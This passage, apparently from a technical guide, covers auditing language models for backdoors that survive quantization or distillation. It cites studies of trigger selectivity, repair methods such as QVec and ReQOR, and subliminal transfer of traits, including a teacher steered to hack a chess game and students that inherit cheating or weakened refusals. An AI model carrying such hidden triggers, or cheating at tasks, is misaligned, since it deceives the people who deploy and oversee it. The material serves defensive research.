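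Similar searches now exist for language models. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another. Averaged over four ordinary open models, the search succeeded 84.0% of the time between two 16-bit formats and 99.5% of the time between a 16-bit format and 8-bit integers.

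*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that looks for broad differences instead of extreme inputs. Two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B refuses more often", and tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This should catch a quantized model that often inserts a brand name or refuses harmless requests, but it would probably miss a behaviour that needs a rare trigger.

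None of the models in the DiffChaser, DFLARE and Wang experiments was known to contain a backdoor. If a search succeeds almost every time on clean models, its success on a suspect model is no evidence of tampering. These searches move an input towards a decision boundary, where a small numerical difference can change the answer. DiffChaser even found disagreements when the developer had only converted a network to another file format, without quantizing it. It succeeded for 4–18% of images with TensorFlow Lite and 85–100% with CoreML.

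To tell a backdoor from a rounding difference, the auditor should check whether the change that made the two models disagree also works on other inputs. A trigger works on many inputs and usually pushes them towards the same answer. The auditor can apply the change to 1,000 other images and count how many switch to one particular label in the quantized model only. A change that only pushed one image across a decision boundary should have little consistent effect on the others. Rounding is also an unlikely explanation if the original and quantized models each favor their own answer by a wide margin. Running the same search on a benign model and its quantized copy shows what results to expect without a backdoor.

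A failed search does not prove that the model is safe. Random noise and blurring are unlikely to produce a specific patch or phrase, so a tool can find thousands of harmless disagreements and still miss the trigger.

### Removing the backdoor with task arithmetic

A user who suspects a backdoor may still want a quantized model. Task arithmetic treats the difference between two sets of weights as a behaviour that one can add or subtract. Yang and colleagues apply this to quantization in a method called QVec. If W is the full-precision model and Q(W) its quantized copy, the change is

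δ = Q(W) − W

The user moves the weights a little in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

W′ = W − αδ, then deploy Q(W′)

where α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the step is 0.1 and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.34 would normally become 0.3, so δ is −0.04. The correction raises the weight to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.31 moves only to 0.313 and still becomes 0.3. The method therefore changes the stored value only for weights near the edge between two values. If weights are spread evenly between those edges and the step stays the same, that is 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23% of them. This disrupts the pattern of rounding on which the backdoor depends, but it also makes the rounding errors larger for those weights, which may explain why the model loses some ability.

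On an 8-bit image classifier, QVec cut attack success from 98.24% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.23% to 88.83%. It worked less well on a smaller network at 4 bits, where 9–18% of attacks still succeeded. For the language model Gemma-2B, it reduced the share of answers containing a planted keyword from 80–93% to 0.07%, the same rate as before quantization, but in NF4 the model's MMLU score fell from 38.9% to 31.9%. Against a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, QVec reduced refusals from 60.7% to 10.3% in one 4-bit format. Adding random noise to the weights before quantizing reduced them to 3.73%, so noise is worth trying as a baseline.

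The user must also choose α. Yang and colleagues try several values, discard those that reduce accuracy too much, and pick the one with the lowest attack success. A user who doesn't know the attack can't do the last step and would have to fix α in advance.

### Repairing the changes inside the network

Seo and colleagues' method, ReQOR, leaves the quantized weights alone and corrects what the layers compute. Comparing a layer's output at the two precisions is misleading, because the layer's input already contains errors from earlier layers. ReQOR therefore gives both versions of the layer the same input x, taken from the quantized model, and records the difference:

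c(x) = full-precision output − quantized output

The method collects these differences on 50 harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they are largest. While the model runs, a small adapter adds back the part of c(x) that lies in those directions. For example, if a layer outputs (4, 2.1) at full precision and (1, 2) after quantization, the difference is (3, 0.1). Restoring only the first direction gives (4, 2), which removes nearly all the error. The method requires no training and no knowledge of the attack.

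Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR on four language models against three kinds of attack. When ReQOR restored every observed direction, average attack success fell below 4% in most settings, with a worst case of 11.34%. MMLU scores were 0.89–3.20 points higher than in the undefended quantized models. Task arithmetic, with α fixed at 0.3, also stopped most of these attacks but lowered MMLU by 4.87–11.44 points.

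The difference was larger for an attack that inserts a few extreme weights, which makes the rounding of other weights much coarser:

| Defence | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.17% | 63.40% |
| Random noise | 58.67% | 62.02% |
| Task arithmetic | 65.58% | 62.25% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 6.92% | 63.58% |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0.33% | 63.95% |

Small changes to the weights probably fail here because the steps are so wide that few weights cross into the next one.

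The full repair increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, compared with 9.74 GiB for the 32-bit originals. A 16-bit version would take about 4.87 GiB, so a user with enough memory for the full repair could instead audit the 16-bit version and run that. The 32-direction repair is more practical at 2.90 GiB. The choice of directions matters, because restoring 32 random ones left most of the attack intact in three test cases.

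ReQOR relies on the backdoor changing the network's computations on harmless prompts. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to hide those changes, and ReQOR might find little to repair in a model attacked this way. If the user has trusted labelled data, a simpler option for a suspicious adapter is to fine-tune it on the quantized model. When Li and colleagues did this to attacked adapters with up to 256 examples, average attack success fell from 75–99% to 0–6%.

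The user should audit the repaired file again, including its behaviour on ordinary tasks. QVec and ReQOR both treat the full-precision model as safe, so neither is designed to remove a backdoor already active in it.

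## How to test whether a distilled language model inherited a backdoor

Unlike quantization, which alters an existing model, distillation trains a new one. A developer who distils a teacher from an outside supplier therefore needs to know whether the student has inherited any backdoor in the teacher. Comparing the two models' answers isn't enough, because a backdoor that transfers completely causes no disagreement on triggered inputs. The developer also has to find out how each model responds to inputs that merely resemble triggered ones, and what the student would have learned from the same data without the teacher.

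### Distillation on clean prompts

Distillation on clean data removes most ordinary backdoors from image classifiers, and early results for language models looked similar. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. Each student started as a clean Llama 2 chat model and learned to match its teacher's next-token probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Every model then received 300 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

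| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Several tokens together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| A chosen topic | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| "SUDO" at the end | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

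Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The last row is more convincing, because attack success fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

When a student doesn't inherit a backdoor, the likely reason is that the triggers almost never occur in the distillation data. Attackers choose rare tokens so that ordinary users don't set off the backdoor by accident, and De Muri and colleagues found the trigger tokens in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Without the trigger, the teacher behaves normally, so the student gets few examples of the backdoor behavior to learn from. When the researchers chose triggers with the distillation data in mind, attack success in students reached about 60%.

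Rare triggers sometimes transfer too. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions. Students trained only on the teachers' written answers refused 1.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2% for models before distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused 6.5–46.0% of prompts with a rare trigger, with an average of 22%. The teachers' probabilities on ordinary questions must therefore have carried some trace of the backdoor. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that a developer who distills from the teacher's probabilities can't rely on trigger-free prompts alone to keep a backdoor out of the student.

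Searching for the exact wording of a planted refusal can miss an inherited backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues at first counted only answers that contained the refusal word for word, and every student scored 0%. When they used a language model to score the answers by meaning, they measured refusal rates of up to 85.5%, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. The scoring model's labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

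### Selectivity and control strings

Sumit and colleagues studied what happens when the distillation data does contain triggers. They distilled Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters to 0.5 billion, Llama 3.2 from 3 billion to 1 billion, and Gemma 3 from 4 billion to 1 billion. Every teacher had the same trigger, the string "tq", and the same planted answer, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The trigger came at the end of the instruction for half of the teachers and at a random gap between words for the other half. With three teachers for each combination of model family and trigger position, there were 18 teacher–student pairs. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and also learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

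A student that refuses after "tq" may have learned to respond to that particular string, or to any odd pair of letters. Attack success is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Sumit and colleagues tested each model on 120 new instructions in eight versions: unchanged, with "tq", and with each of six control strings, such as "zx" and "qv". They sampled eight answers to each version and defined *selectivity* as

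S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

where A is the share of answers that begin with the planted refusal when the trigger is present, and C₁ to C₆ are the shares for the six control strings. A model that responds only to the trigger has a selectivity of 1. A model that responds equally to every odd string, or to none, has a selectivity of 0.

When the trigger was at a random position, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of triggered instructions and 51% of those with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. The students refused 16% of triggered instructions and 19% of those with a control string, so their selectivity was −0.03, a fall of 0.48. The students also refused 12% of unchanged instructions, so the trigger made little difference to them.

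The table gives averages over three pairs, with refusal rates in per cent.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / controls | Student: trigger / controls | Teacher S | Student S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 / 51.4 | 16.1 / 18.6 | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.475 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 / 38.3 | 47.4 / 28.4 | 0.612 | 0.190 | −0.422 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 / 14.1 | 79.2 / 25.5 | 0.858 | 0.537 | −0.321 |
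| Qwen, end | 99.5 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 43.7 | 0.005 | 0.513 | +0.508 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 / 70.6 | 96.9 / 5.8 | 0.294 | 0.910 | +0.616 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 / 13.1 | 97.4 / 16.9 | 0.866 | 0.805 | −0.061 |

For the Llama models with the trigger at the end, a checker who looked only at how often teacher and student disagree would investigate harmless control strings and miss the trigger. Teacher and student differ on only about 3% of triggered instructions, since both nearly always refuse, but they differ on at least 65% of instructions with a control string.

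### Why the trigger's position matters

All nine students were less selective than their teachers when the trigger was at a random position, but all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers when it was at the end.

Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger at the end is easier to learn because it always appears in the same place and in much the same context. The student can then learn a narrow rule from the 150 examples. A trigger at a random position appears in 150 different contexts, and a small student may learn only a vague rule from them, or nothing.

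The change in selectivity from teacher to student also depends on how selective the teacher was. Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end refused after almost any string, so their students could hardly become less selective. The Gemma teachers were already selective, so their students had little room to improve. The three Llama teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, but all three students ended up at about 0.91. This fits the idea that the student learns its own rule from the data, but doesn't prove it.

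Selectivity can fall for different reasons. The Qwen students with a randomly placed trigger mostly failed to learn the backdoor, while the Gemma students learned it but also refused more often after control strings than their teachers did. The developer should therefore report the underlying rates as well as the selectivity.

The choice of control sentences can affect the result. In a further test with Qwen, the trigger was the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." After control sentences about outside circumstances, such as the weather, teachers refused about 83% of the time and students about 85%. After control sentences about the reply, such as a request for a concise answer, refusals rose from about 7% in the teachers to 27% in the students. A test with only the first kind of control would have missed most of this increase.

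The trigger can also work in fewer positions in the student than in the teacher. When Sumit and colleagues moved it from the end of the instruction to the middle, the three Gemma teachers still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time. Their students refused only 10–14% of the time with the trigger in the middle, but 85–88% with it at the end. A developer who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor. Gemma students trained without a teacher showed the same restriction, so the restriction must have come from the training data.

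### What a student learns without the teacher

To find out what the teacher contributes, Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher on the same 3,000 prompts. These students learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and from the planted refusal for each of the 150 triggered prompts. The table compares the students' selectivity.

| Family and trigger position | Distilled student | No-teacher student |
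|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, end | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, end | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, end | 0.805 | 0.771 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama student trained without a teacher was almost as selective as the distilled one. Most of this backdoor therefore came from the 150 poisoned examples, and the teacher's probabilities and other answers added little. An attacker who can insert complete prompt–answer pairs doesn't need to tamper with the teacher. If the teacher wrote the refusals, the developer can discard them and have a trusted model answer the prompts again.

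The Qwen student did need the teacher, as its selectivity was 0.513 with the teacher and 0.013 without it. But the teacher seems to have helped through its ordinary answers rather than by passing on its knowledge of the trigger. A third kind of student, trained on the teacher's written answers without its probabilities, reached 0.398. It trained on the same answers to the triggered prompts as the no-teacher student, so the improvement must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers.

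Sumit and colleagues think a student from the teacher's model family may learn the teacher's style more easily than human writing, which would leave more capacity for learning the few poisoned examples. Training loss was 0.6–1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9–2.1 on the human text, which is consistent with this explanation. A fairer no-teacher student would train on ordinary answers from a trusted model whose style is similar to the teacher's.

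The number of triggered prompts also matters. With 60 instead of 150, the distilled Qwen student's selectivity was only 0.008. With 300, it was 0.535, hardly higher than with 150. With none, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. However, this experiment counted only the exact planted refusal, so it could have missed students that refused in other words. The same kind of scoring missed every inherited backdoor in the tests by Mansurov and colleagues.

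### When the student writes the training text

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers during training and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for them. This can transfer a backdoor more effectively than training on fixed text, even though the student never trains on text from the teacher. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama student with triggers in 2% of the prompts. Attack success was 89.2%, compared with 53.3–61.7% for three methods that use fixed text. Removing harmful answers from the student's training text didn't stop the transfer, because the teacher's probabilities alone were enough to pass on the backdoor.

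The timing of the test also matters, because a backdoor can appear late in training. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a backdoored 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to train a student of the same size on 1,000 clean prompts and 10 triggered ones. Attack success was near zero after eight passes through the data but about 67% after 16. The student became safer on harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have made the training look successful.

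Smaller students learned the backdoor more slowly. With 10 triggered prompts, attack success stayed near zero throughout, but with triggers in 3% of the prompts, attack success on a 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from near zero after eight passes to 81% after 16. Luo and colleagues also limited how strongly the teacher's feedback could change the student at each step, which delayed the backdoor in several settings but didn't reliably prevent it. The developer should therefore test the final model, and test it again after any further training.

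### Running the audit

If the developer knows or suspects a particular trigger, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect at least 100 instructions on which the planted behaviour would be easy to recognize. Use harmful requests if the backdoor makes the model comply with them, and harmless ones if it makes the model refuse.
2. Make a version of each instruction with the trigger, versions with several control strings, and one with neither. The controls should have the same length and general form as the trigger, and some should differ from it by only one character.
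3. Repeat this with the trigger and controls at the start, in the middle and at the end.
4. Give the same inputs to the teacher, the distilled student and a no-teacher student, and sample several answers to each.
5. Score the answers by meaning as well as by exact wording, and calculate the rates and selectivity separately for each position.

If the developer knows the trigger and the planted answer, they can train the no-teacher student on that answer wherever the trigger appears, as in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues. This shows whether the poisoned examples are enough by themselves to implant the backdoor. Otherwise, the developer can train the student on the original dataset's answers, which shows only whether those answers already contained a backdoor.

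Training more than one student of each kind is worthwhile because selectivity can vary between students of the same teacher. Three Qwen students of one teacher had selectivities of 0.447, 0.658 and 0.415, although they differed only in the choice of triggered prompts and the order of training. The number of instructions also limits what one can conclude from a negative result. If none of 120 independent triggered instructions produces the planted answer, the true rate of planted answers could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

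The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes, where "high" and "low" are relative to the rate on unchanged instructions.

| Distilled student, trigger | Distilled student, controls | No-teacher student, trigger | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The teacher contributed, through its probabilities or its answers |
| High | Low | High | The poisoned examples are enough, so the developer must clean the data |
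| High | High | Either | The student learned a broader rule and will also misbehave on harmless inputs |
| Low | Low | Low | No sign of transfer at the positions and training stage tested |
| Low | Low | High | The data can teach the backdoor, so another training run might succeed |

If the distilled student responds to the trigger and the teacher doesn't, the developer should look for poisoned data or a backdoor designed to activate during distillation.

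### When the trigger is unknown

Without the trigger, the developer can't calculate selectivity but can still look for side effects of the backdoor.

The easiest test is to inspect the teacher's written answers. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, about 150 of the 3,000 answers would have been the same refusal. Sorting the answers by their opening words would group these refusals together, and the developer could then search their prompts and find that all of them contain "tq". This is much harder if the planted behaviour varies from answer to answer, as insecure code does. On-policy distillation produces no answers from the teacher, so the developer should save what the student writes during training.

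Adding random short strings to ordinary prompts may also work, because many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end of the prompt refused 99% of the time when given a control string instead. The Llama students refused 5.8% of the time, or about 7 times in 120 prompts, compared with roughly one in 1,000 without an added string. The backdoor is often easier to detect in the teacher, so the developer should test the teacher even if only the student will be deployed. However, these control strings closely resemble the trigger, and random strings would probably work less well if the trigger were a phrase.

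When a student learns a backdoor poorly, the backdoor behavior can appear even without the trigger string. Students trained on data with a randomly placed trigger refused 5.8–12.0% of unchanged instructions, while students trained on trigger-free data refused at most 1.5%.

Other methods try to recover the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the model, using only its weights. In two small language models, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but a training penalty designed to evade the method could push the trigger out of first place.

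*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that extracts poisoned examples a model has memorized, then looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested with backdoors that produce insecure code.

Models don't always output their memorized examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) generated 512 texts from a model with a backdoor about an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. A score based on the difference between two models ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, and the related text would not have activated the backdoor. In this case, disagreement helped narrow the search but did not reveal the trigger. The developer can test any candidate trigger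 from these methods against control strings, as in the procedure above.

### Distillation as a defence

Distillation can also remove a backdoor from a language model if the teacher is clean. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a small trusted model to clean a much larger one. They fine-tune BERT, an older and smaller language model, on clean task data. The large backdoored model then becomes the student and trains on the same data with the loss

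loss = α · cross-entropy + β · KL + γ · feature distance

The first two terms come from ordinary distillation, and the last is the squared distance between the two models' final internal features. Training changes only a small adapter in the large model, which reduces the compute needed.

The table shows the attack success rate (%) after ordinary adapter fine-tuning on clean data and after weak-to-strong distillation. SST-2 contains film-review sentences in two classes, and AG's News contains news articles in four.

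| Task and trigger | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare letters | 99.8 → 2.2 | 99.8 → 6.3 | 92.9 → 7.0 |
| SST-2, added sentence | 99.9 → 9.8 | 90.2 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 10.9 |
| AG's News, rare letters | 83.6 → 7.1 | 98.0 → 9.3 | 98.5 → 6.8 |
| AG's News, added sentence | 90.7 → 8.7 | 91.6 → 32.8 | 99.5 → 8.4 |
| AG's News, sentence structure | 94.8 → 37.6 | 95.2 → 46.8 | 77.6 → 16.4 |

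Matching the internal features accounted for most of the drop in attack success. For Llama 3 with an added sentence as the trigger, cross-entropy and KL left attack success at 84.27%, while cross-entropy and feature matching cut it to 5.39%. Perhaps matching the outputs on clean text changes the student little because a backdoored model already answers clean text correctly.

The cleaned model would also make a good comparison model for some triggers. On SST-2 with the rare-letter trigger, Llama 3 was 96.05% accurate before weak-to-strong distillation and 95.83% after it. Because SST-2 has only two classes, the two versions can disagree on at most 8.1% of ordinary reviews, but they must disagree on at least 97.6% of triggered ones. To clean a model this way, the developer needs a trusted small model, clean labelled data and access to the large model's weights. This is reasonable for a classifier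 but much harder for a general assistant, because no small model is likely to be a good teacher for everything the assistant does.

Weak-to-strong distillation did less well in later tests. Wu and colleagues applied it to backdoored BERT classifiers, and attacks still succeeded 27.25% of the time on SST-2, 17.61% on a set of offensive tweets and 3.34% on AG's News. With their own method, BeDKD, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on all three datasets. However, BeDKD needs the poisoned training set, and better tuning may explain part of its lead.

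A developer who has not yet distilled the model can try to block the backdoor during training. Fu and colleagues replace uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and compare the teacher's next-token probabilities for the original and reworded prompts. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence at a position is above 0.0025, the student learns from the reworded version there. This reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%, compared with 55.0% after fine-tuning on clean data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method assumes the trigger is an uncommon word with a suitable synonym, so it could miss a trigger made of common words.

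If the developer has found the trigger, the backdoored model can serve as its own teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy receives each prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to match the copy's predictions whether or not its own prompt contains the trigger. The developer should repeat the test with control strings, because a student that has learned to ignore one string may still respond to others.

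## Whether distillation exposes or passes on hidden traits

Some hidden traits have no trigger, such as a bias toward one political party, a skill that the developer tried to remove, or a goal that nobody intended. Comparing a teacher model with its distilled student can expose such a trait only if the student lacks it. Often the student acquires the trait too, sometimes from data that contains no mention of it, and then the two models agree. Even a student that lacks a suppressed skill can agree with its teacher on every ordinary test, because the teacher doesn't show the skill either.

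### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. A teacher with some preference writes data that has nothing to do with it, and a student trained on that data acquires the preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, follow the same design:

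1. The experimenter makes a teacher by telling a chat model that it loves cats. The message goes in the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student starts as the same chat model without the system prompt and trains on the remaining sequences.
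5. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

After training on 25,800 sequences, a Qwen2.5-7B student named the cat 87% of the time if training changed only a very small adapter, but 3% if it changed every weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to such adapters. Feng and colleagues found that training every weight also transferred the preference strongly, but needed far more data, such as 500,000 sequences. A small trial run may therefore show no transfer even though the full run would pass the trait on.

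The test can also miss the preference. The same 2026 paper on adapters reports that the preference weakened or vanished when testing used a different system prompt from training. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal in one-word answers, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals are simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and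 student, the student reached 59.8%.

In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The researchers also passed on a triggered backdoor through numbers, though the students responded to only about a quarter of triggered prompts.

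Some skills transferred only through the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained only on the written text learned the format of the answers but could not predict their values.

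### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues explain subliminal learning with an argument about gradients. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for that input. The two models' outputs differ by about Jd, so one gradient step on the squared error moves the student's weights by

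s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, the student therefore either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move, whatever the input is about. If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, the student's step also brings the student closer to the teacher on that trait, or at least no further from it.

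For example, suppose the teacher's change is d = (0.1, 0.2) and the output on a number sequence depends on the two weights with J = (3, 1). The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05), and its overlap with d is 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025. A student with different starting weights might have J = (1, −3). If its output also differs from the teacher's by 0.5, it moves by (0.05, −0.15), and the overlap is −0.025, so matching the teacher's output moves this student away from the teacher's change.

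In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through the argument for a digit classifier with extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and the student learns only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise. They find that the student learns to recognize digits only if the two networks start from the same weights. Having too few extra outputs also weakens the transfer, because they carry less information about the layers that both tasks share.

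Real training takes many steps, so the argument might fail after the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested this on a classifier with three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the students recognized 55.3% of digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. The gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. Removing that component from each step reduced digit accuracy to 10.1%, but the students matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well. A student's match with its teacher on the distillation task therefore doesn't show whether it acquired the trait.

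### Whether shared weights are necessary

Researchers disagree about whether language models need shared starting weights for subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that they do. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the teacher's preference passed to the student through meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, noise should have weakened the transfer, but it became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They conclude that the signal depends on meaningless quirks of the weights, which the student must share. The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because the teacher and student had the same weights.

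Dubiński and colleagues trained a different student, a Nemotron model, on the answers of a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. The student scored 9.5% on the task, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report the opposite result. They used small models that had not yet had chat training, and controlled which parts of the models' history were the same. For students trained on number sequences, the table shows the percentage that assigned the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students.

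| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

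"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining, so even the models in the second row had diverged by the time distillation began. Transfer also occurred between OLMo models that differed in both initial weights and training text. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 5,010 students in the fourth row beat every control, and chance alone would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time.

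However, the effect between different models is usually small. The median excludes students that did not beat the controls, so the average effect is even smaller. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

They found stronger evidence of transfer with on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. But in this method the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the training loss that used only the teacher's top tokens, almost all of the transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one disappeared. Much of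 the on-policy transfer between different models may therefore come from the teacher's probabilities for the animal names themselves.

The two sides tested different things. Hadley and Gultepe studied chat models that shared all their weights, Dubiński and colleagues tested one pair of different models on one skill, and Tang and colleagues looked for small changes in probability across thousands of training runs. The experiments by Tang and colleagues show that transfer can occur without shared weights, but it is much stronger with them when the student trains on number sequences. Choosing a teacher from another family should reduce the risk without eliminating it, and choosing another variant of the same model may help less. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares the Instruct and Think variants of OLMo-3-7B and finds that the internal direction for a trait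 in one also helps to predict the other's number sequences.

### How much of the trait gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured transfer for a more worrying trait, willingness to answer harmful requests. They weakened each teacher's tendency to refuse by changing its internal features, then collected its answers to harmless prompts. The students started as unaltered copies of the same model and trained on those answers. The transfer ratio is

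τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) / (altered teacher's unsafe rate − original teacher's unsafe rate)

The measure of transfer is 0 if the student acquires none of the change and 1 if it acquires all of it. The control student was trained on the original teacher's answers to the same prompts.

| Model and strength of the change | Teacher's unsafe answers | Student's unsafe answers | Transfer ratio |
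|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medium | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2, strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2, strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, medium | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, strong | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

For the strongest Qwen teacher, the calculation is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61.

The same results show when distillation can expose a trait. The medium Llama teacher and its student must differ on at least 40 of the 100 harmful requests, so a checker who tried those requests would notice a large gap. The strongest Qwen teacher and its student must differ on at least 32, but that student is also unsafe most of the time. A checker who compared the models only on harmless prompts might see no problem in either case.

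Konig and colleagues did not test teachers with random changes of the same size, so some of the students' unsafe answers could come from general damage to the teacher rather than its loss of refusals. The strongest change to Llama made 19% of the teacher's outputs degenerate, compared with 1% for the strong change, so the result for the strong change is more reliable.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that a student also picks up its teacher's broad misalignment when the student writes all the training text itself. Transfer was about as strong as when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities on the teacher's text, and stronger than when it trained on that text without those probabilities. As with triggered backdoors, inspecting the training text can't rule out this kind of transfer.

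### Why filtering often fails

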